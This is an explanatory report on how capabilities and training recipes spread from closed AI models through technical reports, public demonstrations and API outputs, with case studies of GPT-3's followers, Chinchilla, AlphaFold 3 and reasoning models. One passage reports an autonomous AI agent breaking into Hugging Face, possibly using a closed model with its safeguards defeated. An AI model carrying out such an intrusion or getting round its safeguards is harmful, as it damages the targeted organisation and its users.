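# How knowledge spreads from closed AI models: technical reports, public demonstrations and API outputs

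## What can spread from a closed model, and by which routes

The developer of a closed AI model keeps its weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets programs send requests to the model and receive its outputs. The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are closed. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

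Other developers can learn from a closed model even though its weights are private. They read what its developer publishes, see from that developer's products what has become possible, and train their own models on outputs they obtain through the API. A follower is a developer that builds a comparable model after another developer has done so. How much a follower gains depends on what there was to learn, which includes more than the weights.

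### What the developer holds

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough chips can run the model.

The developer also has the code that ran the training across thousands of chips, the training data, and the recipe. The recipe covers the model's architecture, the mixture of data, the order of the training stages and the hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training, such as the number of layers or the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call the novel parts of such recipes "algorithmic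 insights". They cite an estimate that about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance. At that average rate, a follower using a year-old recipe needs almost three times the computation for the same result.

A developer's training recipe can exist in code, in internal documents and in the heads of the people who wrote it, and what is in their heads is the hardest to pass on. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell." Experts often cannot fully explain their own decisions. Economists and philosophers call this kind of knowledge tacit, as opposed to explicit knowledge, which people can write down. According to *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission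 of Knowledge* (2025), people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret written instructions and adapt them to real conditions, and they acquire it by working beside someone more experienced. In model training, it might be an engineer's sense of whether a jump in the error two weeks into a run is harmless or the start of a failure that will waste the run. It is much harder to explain in a paper how the staff knew when to change the learning rate than to report the rate itself.

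### How a language model is built, and what an API returns

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token i is then exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j, where zᵢ is the logit for token i. The training program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 2.3 if p was 0.1, and about 0.7 if p was 0.5. Through many small adjustments over an enormous body of text, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pretraining takes weeks or months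 on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet much use as an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers, usually with the same loss as before. This stage uses far less data, and the quality of the data matters more. The answers can come from people or from another model. Training on another model's answers is called distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model.

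In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries a task many times without an answer to copy, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grades may come from people's preferences between answers or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers also use RL to improve a model's reasoning traces, the text it writes before its final answer.

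An API exposes very little of this. A customer's program sends a prompt and a few settings, and receives generated text along with details such as the number of tokens and the reason the text ended. Some providers (the companies that run closed models and sell access to them) also return probabilities for the likeliest tokens at each position. Many hide the reasoning trace or replace it with a summary. The weights and training data stay with the provider. The customer is also often dealing with more than a model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with content processing, web access and other software. A follower who collects outputs may therefore capture the combined behaviour of a model and its filters. The provider can also log requests, refuse them, and close the account.

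### Diffusion and its mechanisms

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies Ben Cottier wrote in 2022 for the think tank Rethink Priorities, defines diffusion as the spread of artifacts among different actors. An artifact may be a trained model, code, a dataset or an algorithmic insight. Cottier describes several mechanisms of diffusion. In open publication, the artifact's creators make it public or permit someone else to. In replication, another developer trains a model from scratch with an identical architecture and gets within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks (standard tests). In incremental research, a developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result. The introduction also names theft and the leaking of information, which Cottier left out of his case studies because they did not seem to have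 mattered up to then.

His definition of replication is strict. People also use the word more loosely to mean building any comparable system from public information, without the original weights. This looser sense is more useful for closed models because a follower rarely knows the architecture well enough to copy it exactly.

Cottier's mechanisms describe how a follower gets an artifact, but not where the follower's knowledge came from. With a closed model, that knowledge has three main public sources. The first is the technical report, the developer's own paper on how it built a model and how well the model performs. The second is the proof-of-concept release, which is a public model, product or demonstration that shows outsiders that a capability is possible, but not how to achieve it. The third is the model's outputs, which a follower can study for clues or use as training data.

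### One follower, three routes

Suppose a company with forty engineers, a few thousand chips and a decent base model of its own wants to match a closed model that fixes bugs in large software projects.

If the provider has published a technical report, another company may learn from it that RL on programming tasks, graded by automatic tests, produced most of the improvement. It can then drop some of the approaches it was considering. If it had ten, and each would have cost $2 million to try properly, narrowing them to two saves up to $16 million. But reports tend to include little detail about data and failed attempts, so the company still has to assemble thousands of programming tasks with reliable tests and find settings that keep training stable on its own chips.

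Without the report, the company can still learn from the product that some existing method can do the task, and roughly how fast and cheaply the model does it. That can decide whether the project happens. Suppose the project costs $20 million and would earn $50 million if it worked. At a 30% chance of success the expected return is $15 million, and a sensible manager declines. If the demonstration raises the estimated chance to 80%, the expected return is $40 million, and the company has a reason to pay for the search even though it has learned nothing about the method. In the GPT-3 cases, Cottier ranked publicity about the model's capabilities first among the factors that sped up followers. Some methods are also easy to guess once the product is out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders readily notice and reverse-engineer,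 while a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

With API access, the company can send in 50,000 fault reports, keep the repairs that pass their tests, and use them as examples for SFT. This gives it samples of the behaviour it wants without having to find out how the provider produced that behaviour. It still needs a base model good enough to learn from the examples, prompts that cover the range of real faults, and a way to discard bad repairs that happen to pass. If it stops at SFT, it also has no RL method of its own, and it will have to start collecting again when the provider's next model comes out. Distillation needs a teacher that already exists, so Bengio and colleagues say that developers cannot use it directly to advance the state of the art, though it can speed up the spread of capabilities even from closed models.

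Each route has reduced the company's costs or its uncertainty, but none has given it a finished system. The routes work better together, because the demonstration justifies the budget, the report narrows the range of methods to try, and the outputs substitute for data the company lacks. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, of which only around $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer could repeat the result for a fraction of the price. But the estimate covers only one company in one year, and the other nine-tenths doesn't measure what a follower would save, because it includes work for later models,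 as well as synthetic data that a follower would also have to make or buy.

The saving also depends on who receives the knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a training recipe is useful only to someone with the computation, data and engineers to carry it out, though someone without them could sell it on. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the gain from distillation probably also varies with the capability the follower is after and the follower's own skill, and outsiders have trouble measuring it. It is also hard to credit any route with a follower's progress, because two developers can arrive at the same idea independently. Some insights give their owner a lead of only a few weeks before someone else finds them, so a follower that read about a method might soon have worked it out anyway.

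### Stolen weights and departing staff

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model the same day and adapt it to new purposes without doing any research. Someone who has learned a method has to train a model before getting anything from it, but can then reuse the method on later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the difference with RL from human feedback, the technique of grading answers by people's preferences. A rival who had obtained it before its publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have used it to improve every language model it trained from then on.

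During distillation, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and the follower still has to train its own model. Distillation can still look like theft, and providers call it a distillation attack when it breaks their terms of use.

People who change jobs take tacit knowledge with them, which reports and outputs mostly lack. An engineer who has overseen several large training runs can tell a new employer which problems to ignore. Some of this knowledge can also spread through conversation, without anyone changing jobs. In a workshop for the RAND study, twenty specialists in AI and security rated the human routes, such as an adversary cultivating staff or an employee talking too freely, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill. These routes make the public ones harder to assess, because when a follower suddenly improves, an outsider usually cannot tell whether it read a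 paper, hired someone or trained on a rival's outputs.

### Why the spread matters for safety

A provider that finds its closed model helping people write malware can block those requests and ban the accounts. Once a follower releases an open-weight model with the same ability, nobody can do this for the copies already downloaded. More people could then misuse the capability, and everyone else has from its first appearance until it is generally available to prepare. Epoch AI, reviewing its 2025 findings, expected frontier capabilities to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. Just Security describes a US national security interest in keeping capabilities extracted from closed models out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. Cottier lists the size of the leader's advantage and the number of serious contenders among the main things diffusion changes. A developer with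 a rival three months behind has less time to hold a model back for testing than one with a rival two years behind.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues report that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and test most of the advanced models, and that this makes independent study harder. Researchers can examine the internals of an open-weight model in ways that no API permits. If no one else could build comparable models, a handful of companies would decide who may use the most capable systems, for what purposes and at what price.

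That dependence can matter in an emergency. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into the company, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Its staff wanted to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and first tried closed models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model under their own control, but weaker evidence for the benefits of diffusion from closed models, because the disclosure does not discuss how much of GLM-5.2's capability came from them. Hugging Face also did not know at the time whether the attacker had used a closed model with its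 safeguards defeated or an open-weight model with none.

Cottier thought in 2022 that it would be beneficial overall if the leading developers published less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the question highly contested and don't take a side. They think the answer depends largely on what spreads, since a technique that improves medical reasoning is a different case from one that makes it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction. They suggest paying particular attention to methods that developers apply after pretraining, because these are cheap and a small team could use them to strengthen an open-weight model it could not have afforded to train.

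## Technical reports: what they disclose and how others build from them

OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described the model in enough detail for a reader to work out its size, computing needs and much of its training schedule. Few closed developers have published as much about a leading model since, so the paper is a good test of how far other developers can get in reproducing a closed model from its published description.

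### The GPT-3 paper as a builder would read it

GPT-3 is a transformer, a neural network that passes text through a stack of similar layers. Brown and colleagues give it 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which means that each token travels through the network as a list of 12,288 numbers. Every layer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on information from earlier tokens. This part uses four square tables of weights, each as wide and as tall as the list is long, so it holds 4 × width² weights. The layer's feedforward part then expands each token's list to four times its length and shrinks it again. That takes two tables of 4 × width² weights each, or 8 × width² in all. The whole model therefore has roughly

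12 × layers × width² = 12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 174 billion weights,

which researchers also call parameters. Another 0.6 billion or so sit mainly in the table that turns each item of the vocabulary into a list of numbers. The total of 174.6 billion matches the figure in the paper's appendix, and the familiar 175 billion is the rounded version.

The amount of computation follows almost as easily. To make a prediction, the program does one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations per parameter per token. Brown and colleagues trained the model on 300 billion tokens, so

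6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

Their own figure is 3.14 × 10²³. It leaves out some of the attention computation, which they estimate is less than a tenth of the total for models like these.

A builder can use that number to estimate training time and cost. Brown and colleagues name the chip they used, NVIDIA's V100, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. They don't say how many chips they had or how close to peak speed they ran them. At 21% of peak, a figure reported elsewhere, a thousand V100s would need about 139 days. A team that reached only 10% with the same chips would need most of a year.

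The paper also gives the hyperparameters. Each training step used 3.2 million tokens, which implies about 94,000 steps. The learning rate rose to 0.00006 over the first 375 million tokens, then fell gradually to a tenth of that over 260 billion. The paper lists settings for the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), for the gradual increase in batch size at the start, and for seven smaller versions of the model, which others could build for practice. Knowing these settings saves work, but perhaps less than expected. In his case studies, Cottier estimated that knowing every hyperparameter saves between 1% and 20% of the computing cost of replicating such a model. The volunteer research group EleutherAI copied many of GPT-3's settings for its own model, and his best guess is that this shortened the project by two weeks.

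Brown and colleagues disclose more about their data than people tend to remember. They started with 45 terabytes of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and cut it to 570 gigabytes. They trained a simple classifier to tell curated text from raw web text, scored every page from 0 to 1, and kept a page if a random draw came out higher than 1 minus its score. They also give the distribution of the draws, so a reader can calculate that a page scoring 0.9 had about a 42% chance of being kept, a page scoring 0.5 had less than 3%, and a page scoring 0 had about 0.2%. They then removed near-duplicates and mixed in better sources. The training text was 60% Common Crawl, 22% WebText2 (another collection of web pages), 8% from each of two book collections, and 3% Wikipedia. Another team could rebuild the Common Crawl and Wikipedia portions. The books would be harder to rebuild, because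 the paper identifies them only as "Books1" and "Books2" and says they came from the internet.

### How one later finding changed the recipe

A developer who copied GPT-3's proportions from the paper would have trained too large a model on too little text for the computation used. OpenAI had chosen those proportions in light of Kaplan and colleagues (2020), who found that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and text should grow at the same rate. With ten times the computation, each should grow about 3.2 times.

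They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. One of their methods was to fix a budget of computation, spend all of it on models of different sizes, and see which ended with the lowest loss. A very small model cannot absorb much of what it reads, and a very large one uses up the budget before it has read enough, so the best size lies in between. They did this for nine budgets and extended the trend upwards. Another method was to fit a formula to all the results:

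L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it is trained on more text. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, GPT-3's limited size adds about 0.06 to its loss and its limited training data adds about 0.25, so more text would have improved it far more than extra parameters.

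Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong partly because they used the same learning-rate schedule for every run. The learning rate should reach its lowest point at about the time training ends. Loss measured partway through a long schedule is higher than it would be in a run planned to stop there, so training on less text looks less useful than it is. This distorted the comparison between adding text and adding parameters.

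DeepMind then tested the prediction at full scale. It trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same computation as its earlier closed model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. The change in size and data may not explain the whole gain over Gopher, because DeepMind also switched to a better optimiser and changed how it split text into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also point out that this is only one pair of models. But Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects, and a smaller model also takes less computation to run.

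Chinchilla's ratio is 20 tokens per parameter. Applied to GPT-3's budget, it makes D equal to 20N, so the computation is 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Setting that equal to 3.15 × 10²³ gives

N ≈ 51 billion parameters, D ≈ 1 trillion tokens.

The same computation should therefore have been used to train a model less than a third of GPT-3's size on more than three times as much text. The 51 billion figure is approximate. For Gopher, which used somewhat more computation, the team's methods put the best size anywhere from 40 to 70 billion parameters. Cottier instead estimated the least computation needed to match GPT-3, and got a third of the original, with a model of about 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. He used the formula above, which gives smaller models than the team's other methods do, so he may have overestimated the saving.

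DeepMind did not release Chinchilla's weights, but other developers still used the finding. To compare its own models with DeepMind's results, the chip company Cerebras estimated points from a plot in the Chinchilla paper, by eye or by measurement, and fitted a curve to them (*Cerebras-GPT*, 2023). It also found that 20 tokens per parameter was close to the best ratio on the Pile, a public dataset separate from DeepMind's. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), several other groups have confirmed that parameters and text should grow together, though one found that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality text.

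Developers have since deliberately moved away from the ratio. It gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects millions of users will spend extra on training to get a smaller model, which is cheaper to run. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives two examples. Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount, and the developers of OLMo-7B, a small open model, used 17.5 times the Chinchilla amount. A follower who knows the rule can estimate what such a choice costs.

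### What the papers leave out

A follower who had both papers in 2022 still had a good deal to find out. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on MassiveText, its own collection, which outsiders could not download. OpenAI trained its web-page classifier on curated text, some of which it did not release either. A follower could use the descriptions to build something similar, but had to check whether it was good enough.

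Brown and colleagues don't describe any runs that OpenAI abandoned or settings it tried and rejected. They do admit to one mistake, a bug in the software meant to remove benchmark questions from the training text. They found it too late, and retraining would have cost too much. The lack of information about failed runs may be the most expensive gap for developers trying to build a similar model, since they could spend money repeating the same failures.

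Large training runs also go wrong partway through, and the GPT-3 paper doesn't describe how OpenAI's staff handled this. Some later developers disclosed more. In its 2022 paper on PaLM, a closed model, Google reported that the loss jumped on about twenty occasions during training. Each time, the engineers restarted from a point about a hundred steps before the jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data. Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, an attempt to copy GPT-3. Over about two months, they restarted the run by hand at least 35 times because of hardware faults. When training became unstable, they went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate. The logbook put in writing some of what people usually learn from colleagues.

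Training a model as large as GPT-3 is also an engineering problem. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's weights alone take up 350 gigabytes, and a V100 chip holds at most 32. A common training set-up needs around 16 bytes per parameter, or 2.8 terabytes, so the developer has to spread a single copy of the model across nearly ninety chips and keep them all busy. OpenAI's paper covers this in two or three sentences. Its list of contributors credits people for writing fast code for the chips, saving memory and working out how to divide up the model, but doesn't explain their methods. Researchers at NVIDIA filled much of the gap in April 2021 with a paper on training across thousands of chips and free software called Megatron-LM. Meta, EleutherAI, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and the international BigScience project all used that software for their own large models. Other groups may therefore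 publish what a developer leaves out of its report. Rethink Priorities uses the term "diffusion cascade" for the way the spread of datasets, tools and smaller models speeds up the spread of the closed model itself.

### How long GPT-3's followers took

Cottier's case studies are the most careful attempt to find out how other developers used these disclosures. He chose nine models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token, the model learned by predicting text, and its training took at least 10²³ operations. The other two, PanGu-alpha (from the Chinese company Huawei and several partners) and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, were clearly weaker, but he thought their developers worth studying. He also surveyed every model he could find up to September 2022 and counted thirteen that met the definition. For each case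 study, he estimated dates, costs and team sizes from published papers and correspondence with people who had worked on the models, and gave a range that he thought 90% likely to contain the true value.

DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, within seven months of GPT-3's release, but didn't announce it for another year. The first deliberate copy of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after GPT-3, in May 2022. It was also the first model of about GPT-3's quality whose weights were available to many outsiders. People had to apply for them, and Cottier thought that hundreds to thousands of researchers would qualify.

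Neither figure measures how long it takes to build from a report. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, before the GPT-3 paper came out. GPT-3, he said, "did add an organizational push". So the seven months include none of DeepMind's early work, while the 23 months include a long stretch in which Meta was not trying. The copying itself was quick, by Cottier's estimates:

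| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Total computing cost, with experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

Most of the fall in cost came from better chips. Meta used NVIDIA's A100, which rented for about the same price as the V100 and had two and a half times the peak speed and more than twice the memory. Meta reported running its chips at 47% of their peak. At that rate, a thousand A100s would complete GPT-3's computation in about 25 days, compared with 139 days for OpenAI's chips.

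Even at the lower price, computation was the main obstacle. Cottier estimated that for an average project of this kind, it cost sixteen times as much as salaries, with a range from 3 to 81, and about thirty times as much as collecting the raw text. The second obstacle was a shortage of people who knew how to train models at this scale. Money and skill can replace each other to some extent. Cottier thought that only the best three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 on a computing budget of around $2 million, because it left almost no room for mistakes. With $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have managed, since they could afford mistakes. Data did not hold followers back much, and neither did algorithmic insights, most of which were in print.

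The richest developers, such as Google and DeepMind, already had the chips, staff and data. According to Cottier, they lacked the conviction that large language models were worth the money. Google took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3, which he attributes to its attention being elsewhere. He therefore thinks publicity sped followers up more than donated computation or free software did. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought the work at both laboratories forward by six months, but his range runs from one month to 18, and he could not separate the paper's effect from that of inside knowledge or the excitement that followed. This leaves unclear how much the report itself contributed. The most valuable part of the GPT-3 paper may have been its results, which readers could understand without studying the hyperparameters.

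Cottier acknowledges that much of this is uncertain. Many of his estimates span a factor of ten, he generalises from a few cases in one narrow field, and several of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on data. He could also count only the models that people had made public. The 23-month figure depends on accepting OPT-175B as a replication of GPT-3. He did so because it scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average over fourteen benchmarks, which was the limit he allowed. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse overall. If so, the 23-month figure is too low, and nobody had openly replicated GPT-3 by the time he finished.

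EleutherAI formed in July 2020 to make a public replication of GPT-3, but stopped at 20 billion parameters. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, described the result as the largest model of its type with public weights, as far as they knew. Cottier counts it as a failed replication, as part of his case that small groups could not do what Meta did. The objection is that EleutherAI could have reached GPT-3's size but chose not to.

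EleutherAI may have been able to copy GPT-3 and had reason not to. Two people did most of the work on its GPT-NeoX-20B model, reached 38% of their chips' peak speed and needed few trial runs, so the group evidently had the skill. Within weeks of the model's release, the Chinchilla paper had also made a faithful copy of GPT-3 look like a waste of computation. But EleutherAI did not own the chips. CoreWeave, a cloud company, had lent them for free, and Cottier estimates that the group used between a sixth and a third of the computation that GPT-3 took. Whether EleutherAI could have copied GPT-3 therefore depends on whether a sponsor would have paid for several times as much computation, which nobody tested. Cottier's method can't settle the question, because a record of who built such a model is little evidence of who else was able to.

 

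### AlphaFold 3, a faster case

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published it in *Nature* in May 2024. The paper included pseudocode, a step-by-step outline of the algorithm, but no runnable code. Scientists could use the model only through a website that limited daily predictions and barred commercial work. Many complained in an open letter that they could not check or extend the results.

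Others started rebuilding AlphaFold 3 straight away. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August, and the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. DeepMind published its code in November and offered the weights to academics on request. That month, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 with a licence that allowed commercial use. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also built a version. The first reimplementations took about four months, compared with almost two years for the first deliberate copy of GPT-3.

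Three other things helped besides the pseudocode. The experimental structures that the model learns from are in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Training takes far less computation than GPT-3 did, which puts it within reach of a start-up or a well-funded university group. And DeepMind had released the code of the previous version, AlphaFold 2, so people in the field already had a working system to modify. One case can't show which of these mattered most, but it fits Cottier's view that a lack of computation slowed GPT-3's followers more than a lack of information did.

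### The retreat from disclosure

OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published in March 2023, broke with the earlier practice. It stated that GPT-4 was a transformer trained to predict text, using public and licensed data, and then trained further with human feedback. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing the model's size, further details of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of computation, the make-up of the data or the training method. The two calculations that work for GPT-3 can't be done for GPT-4 from this report, because it omits every number used in them.

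In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI stated that it had predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computation. Other developers could learn from this that small experiments, if set up well, can guide a much larger training run, but the report doesn't explain how to set them up.

Closed developers now usually publish a system card with a new model, which mainly describes what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. The card tends to cover the training data in a single paragraph. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), for example, lists public web pages, data from third parties and contractors, data from users who agreed to its use, and synthetic data generated by Anthropic. It doesn't give the amount of each or describe how Anthropic filtered them.

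Google disclosed a little more in its 2025 report on the Gemini 2.5 models, which it identifies as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for any given token. The report also describes how Google trained the smaller models by distillation from larger ones and how training continues when some of the chips fail. Other developers can use this information to rule out some designs and choose which to try first, but they still have to work out the sizes, proportions and schedules themselves.

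The best attempt to measure the trend is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Training data and computation are among the subjects the thirteen companies disclose least about. Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14 points, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that neither shares any information about its training data.

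The size of the fall is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Every company in the 2024 index had submitted a report, often with facts it had never published before. In 2025 some did not, and the researchers gathered information on six companies themselves. But the new companies can't account for the whole fall, because companies that were in the index both years also scored lower. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6. Some information was also withdrawn, which a change in scoring can't explain. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that its main model had taken 6 × 10²³ operations to train, but in 2025 it gave no figure.

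The index is only a rough guide to the spread of methods, though. Only 34 of its indicators concern the data, computation and other resources that go into a model. Many of the rest cover usage policies, whistleblower protection, incident handling and similar topics, which matter to the public but don't help an engineer build a rival model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average only 30 points, below several closed developers, yet they have published some of the most useful training recipes of recent years.

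### Where the detailed recipes come from now

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, shows how much a recent report can contain. Its report on DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, gives 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion work on each token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. For a mixture-of-experts model, the six-operations rule applies to the active parameters:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

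DeepSeek also states that this stage took 2.66 million hours of chip time. Dividing the total number of operations by that time gives about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, which a competitor can compare with its own efficiency. The GPT-3 paper doesn't allow this comparison. DeepSeek's report also explains how the company used low-precision arithmetic to save time and kept the chips from waiting for one another.

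A month later, the company's report on DeepSeek-R1 described how to train a reasoning model with RL. OpenAI had shown its own reasoning model, o1, some four months earlier without giving the method. DeepSeek graded answers with simple rules, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was right. It also briefly described two approaches that had not worked for it, information that reports usually omit. One was a model that grades each step of the reasoning, and the other was a search through possible lines of reasoning, like the one in game-playing programs. Meta also disclosed breakdowns in its 2024 paper on Llama 3, where it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training the largest version.

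The companies with the strongest open-weight models seem to guard their training data much as closed developers do, even when they release the architecture and finished weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Some noncommercial projects do publish everything. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland released its model's weights, data and training code.

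Closed developers can read all of this too, and at least one has acknowledged borrowing from it. For PaLM, one of the most expensive training runs in the world at the time, Google ran the attention and feedforward parts of each layer in parallel instead of one after the other. It credited the idea to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open-weight model that came out of EleutherAI's circle of volunteers in 2021, and reported that the change made training about 15% faster at large scale. Closed developers now rarely describe their architectures, so outsiders are unlikely to spot similar borrowing, and any count of who learned from whom will understate what closed developers have taken.

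## Public demonstrations that show a capability is possible

When a developer puts a product on sale, competitors can try it and learn that the problem has a solution, even if the developer publishes nothing about its methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others realise they can do it too and put their effort into reimplementing it. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy ran the second 46 days later. But Landy had been trying for years and had already come within a few seconds, so it is hard to know how much Bannister's run helped him. It is similarly hard to know how much seeing a rival's product helps an AI company match it.

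### How a demonstration changes a follower's plans

In the earlier example of a company that wanted to match a bug-fixing model, a demonstration made the project worth funding by raising its estimated chance of success. To see where such a rise comes from, suppose a company is considering a project that would cost $30 million and be worth $100 million if it worked. Its engineers think they have a 60% chance of finding an affordable method if there is one. But nobody has built such a system, and they put the chance that an affordable method exists at one in six. Their overall chance of success is

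1/6 × 60% = 10%,

so the expected return is $10 million, a third of the cost. Then a rival releases a product that does the job. If the engineers are now sure that an affordable method exists, their chance of success is 60% and the expected return is $60 million. The project is worth funding at any chance above 30%, so it goes ahead. The chance would rise less if they suspected that the rival's method needed far more chips than they have.

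A demonstration also makes followers more persistent. Suppose the company had gone ahead without one, spent the whole budget and found nothing. The engineers had a 40% chance of missing a method that existed, so by Bayes' rule the chance that one exists would have fallen from 17% to

(1/6 × 0.4) / (1/6 × 0.4 + 5/6) ≈ 7%,

and most managers would stop there. After a rival's release, the same failure only means that the engineers looked in the wrong place.

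The product also rules out some approaches. If it answers in two seconds, its developer can't be running an hour-long search for each question. Published scores give other teams a target. A team that reaches 50% on a test might assume that no model can do much better, unless it knows that a rival has reached 75%. Chips and engineers are scarce even in rich companies, and a team that can point to a rival's product can make a better case for getting them.

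### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that the company had used large-scale RL to improve the model's reasoning traces. Two charts showed accuracy rising steadily with the computation used for RL and with the computation the model used to think before answering. OpenAI did not disclose the training data, the RL algorithm or how it graded the model's attempts. It showed customers only a summary of each reasoning trace, partly for competitive reasons, but published full traces for a few sample problems.

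The scores were hard to ignore. On the 2024 papers of AIME, an exam for strong American school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems on average. The full version of o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74%. Other developers soon had reasoning models of their own:

| Date | Model | AIME 2024 score, one attempt per problem | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|---|
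| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | 44.6% | Access through ChatGPT and an API, with summarised reasoning |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | 52.5% | A web chatbot with visible reasoning |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% | The weights |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 79.8% | The weights and a detailed report |

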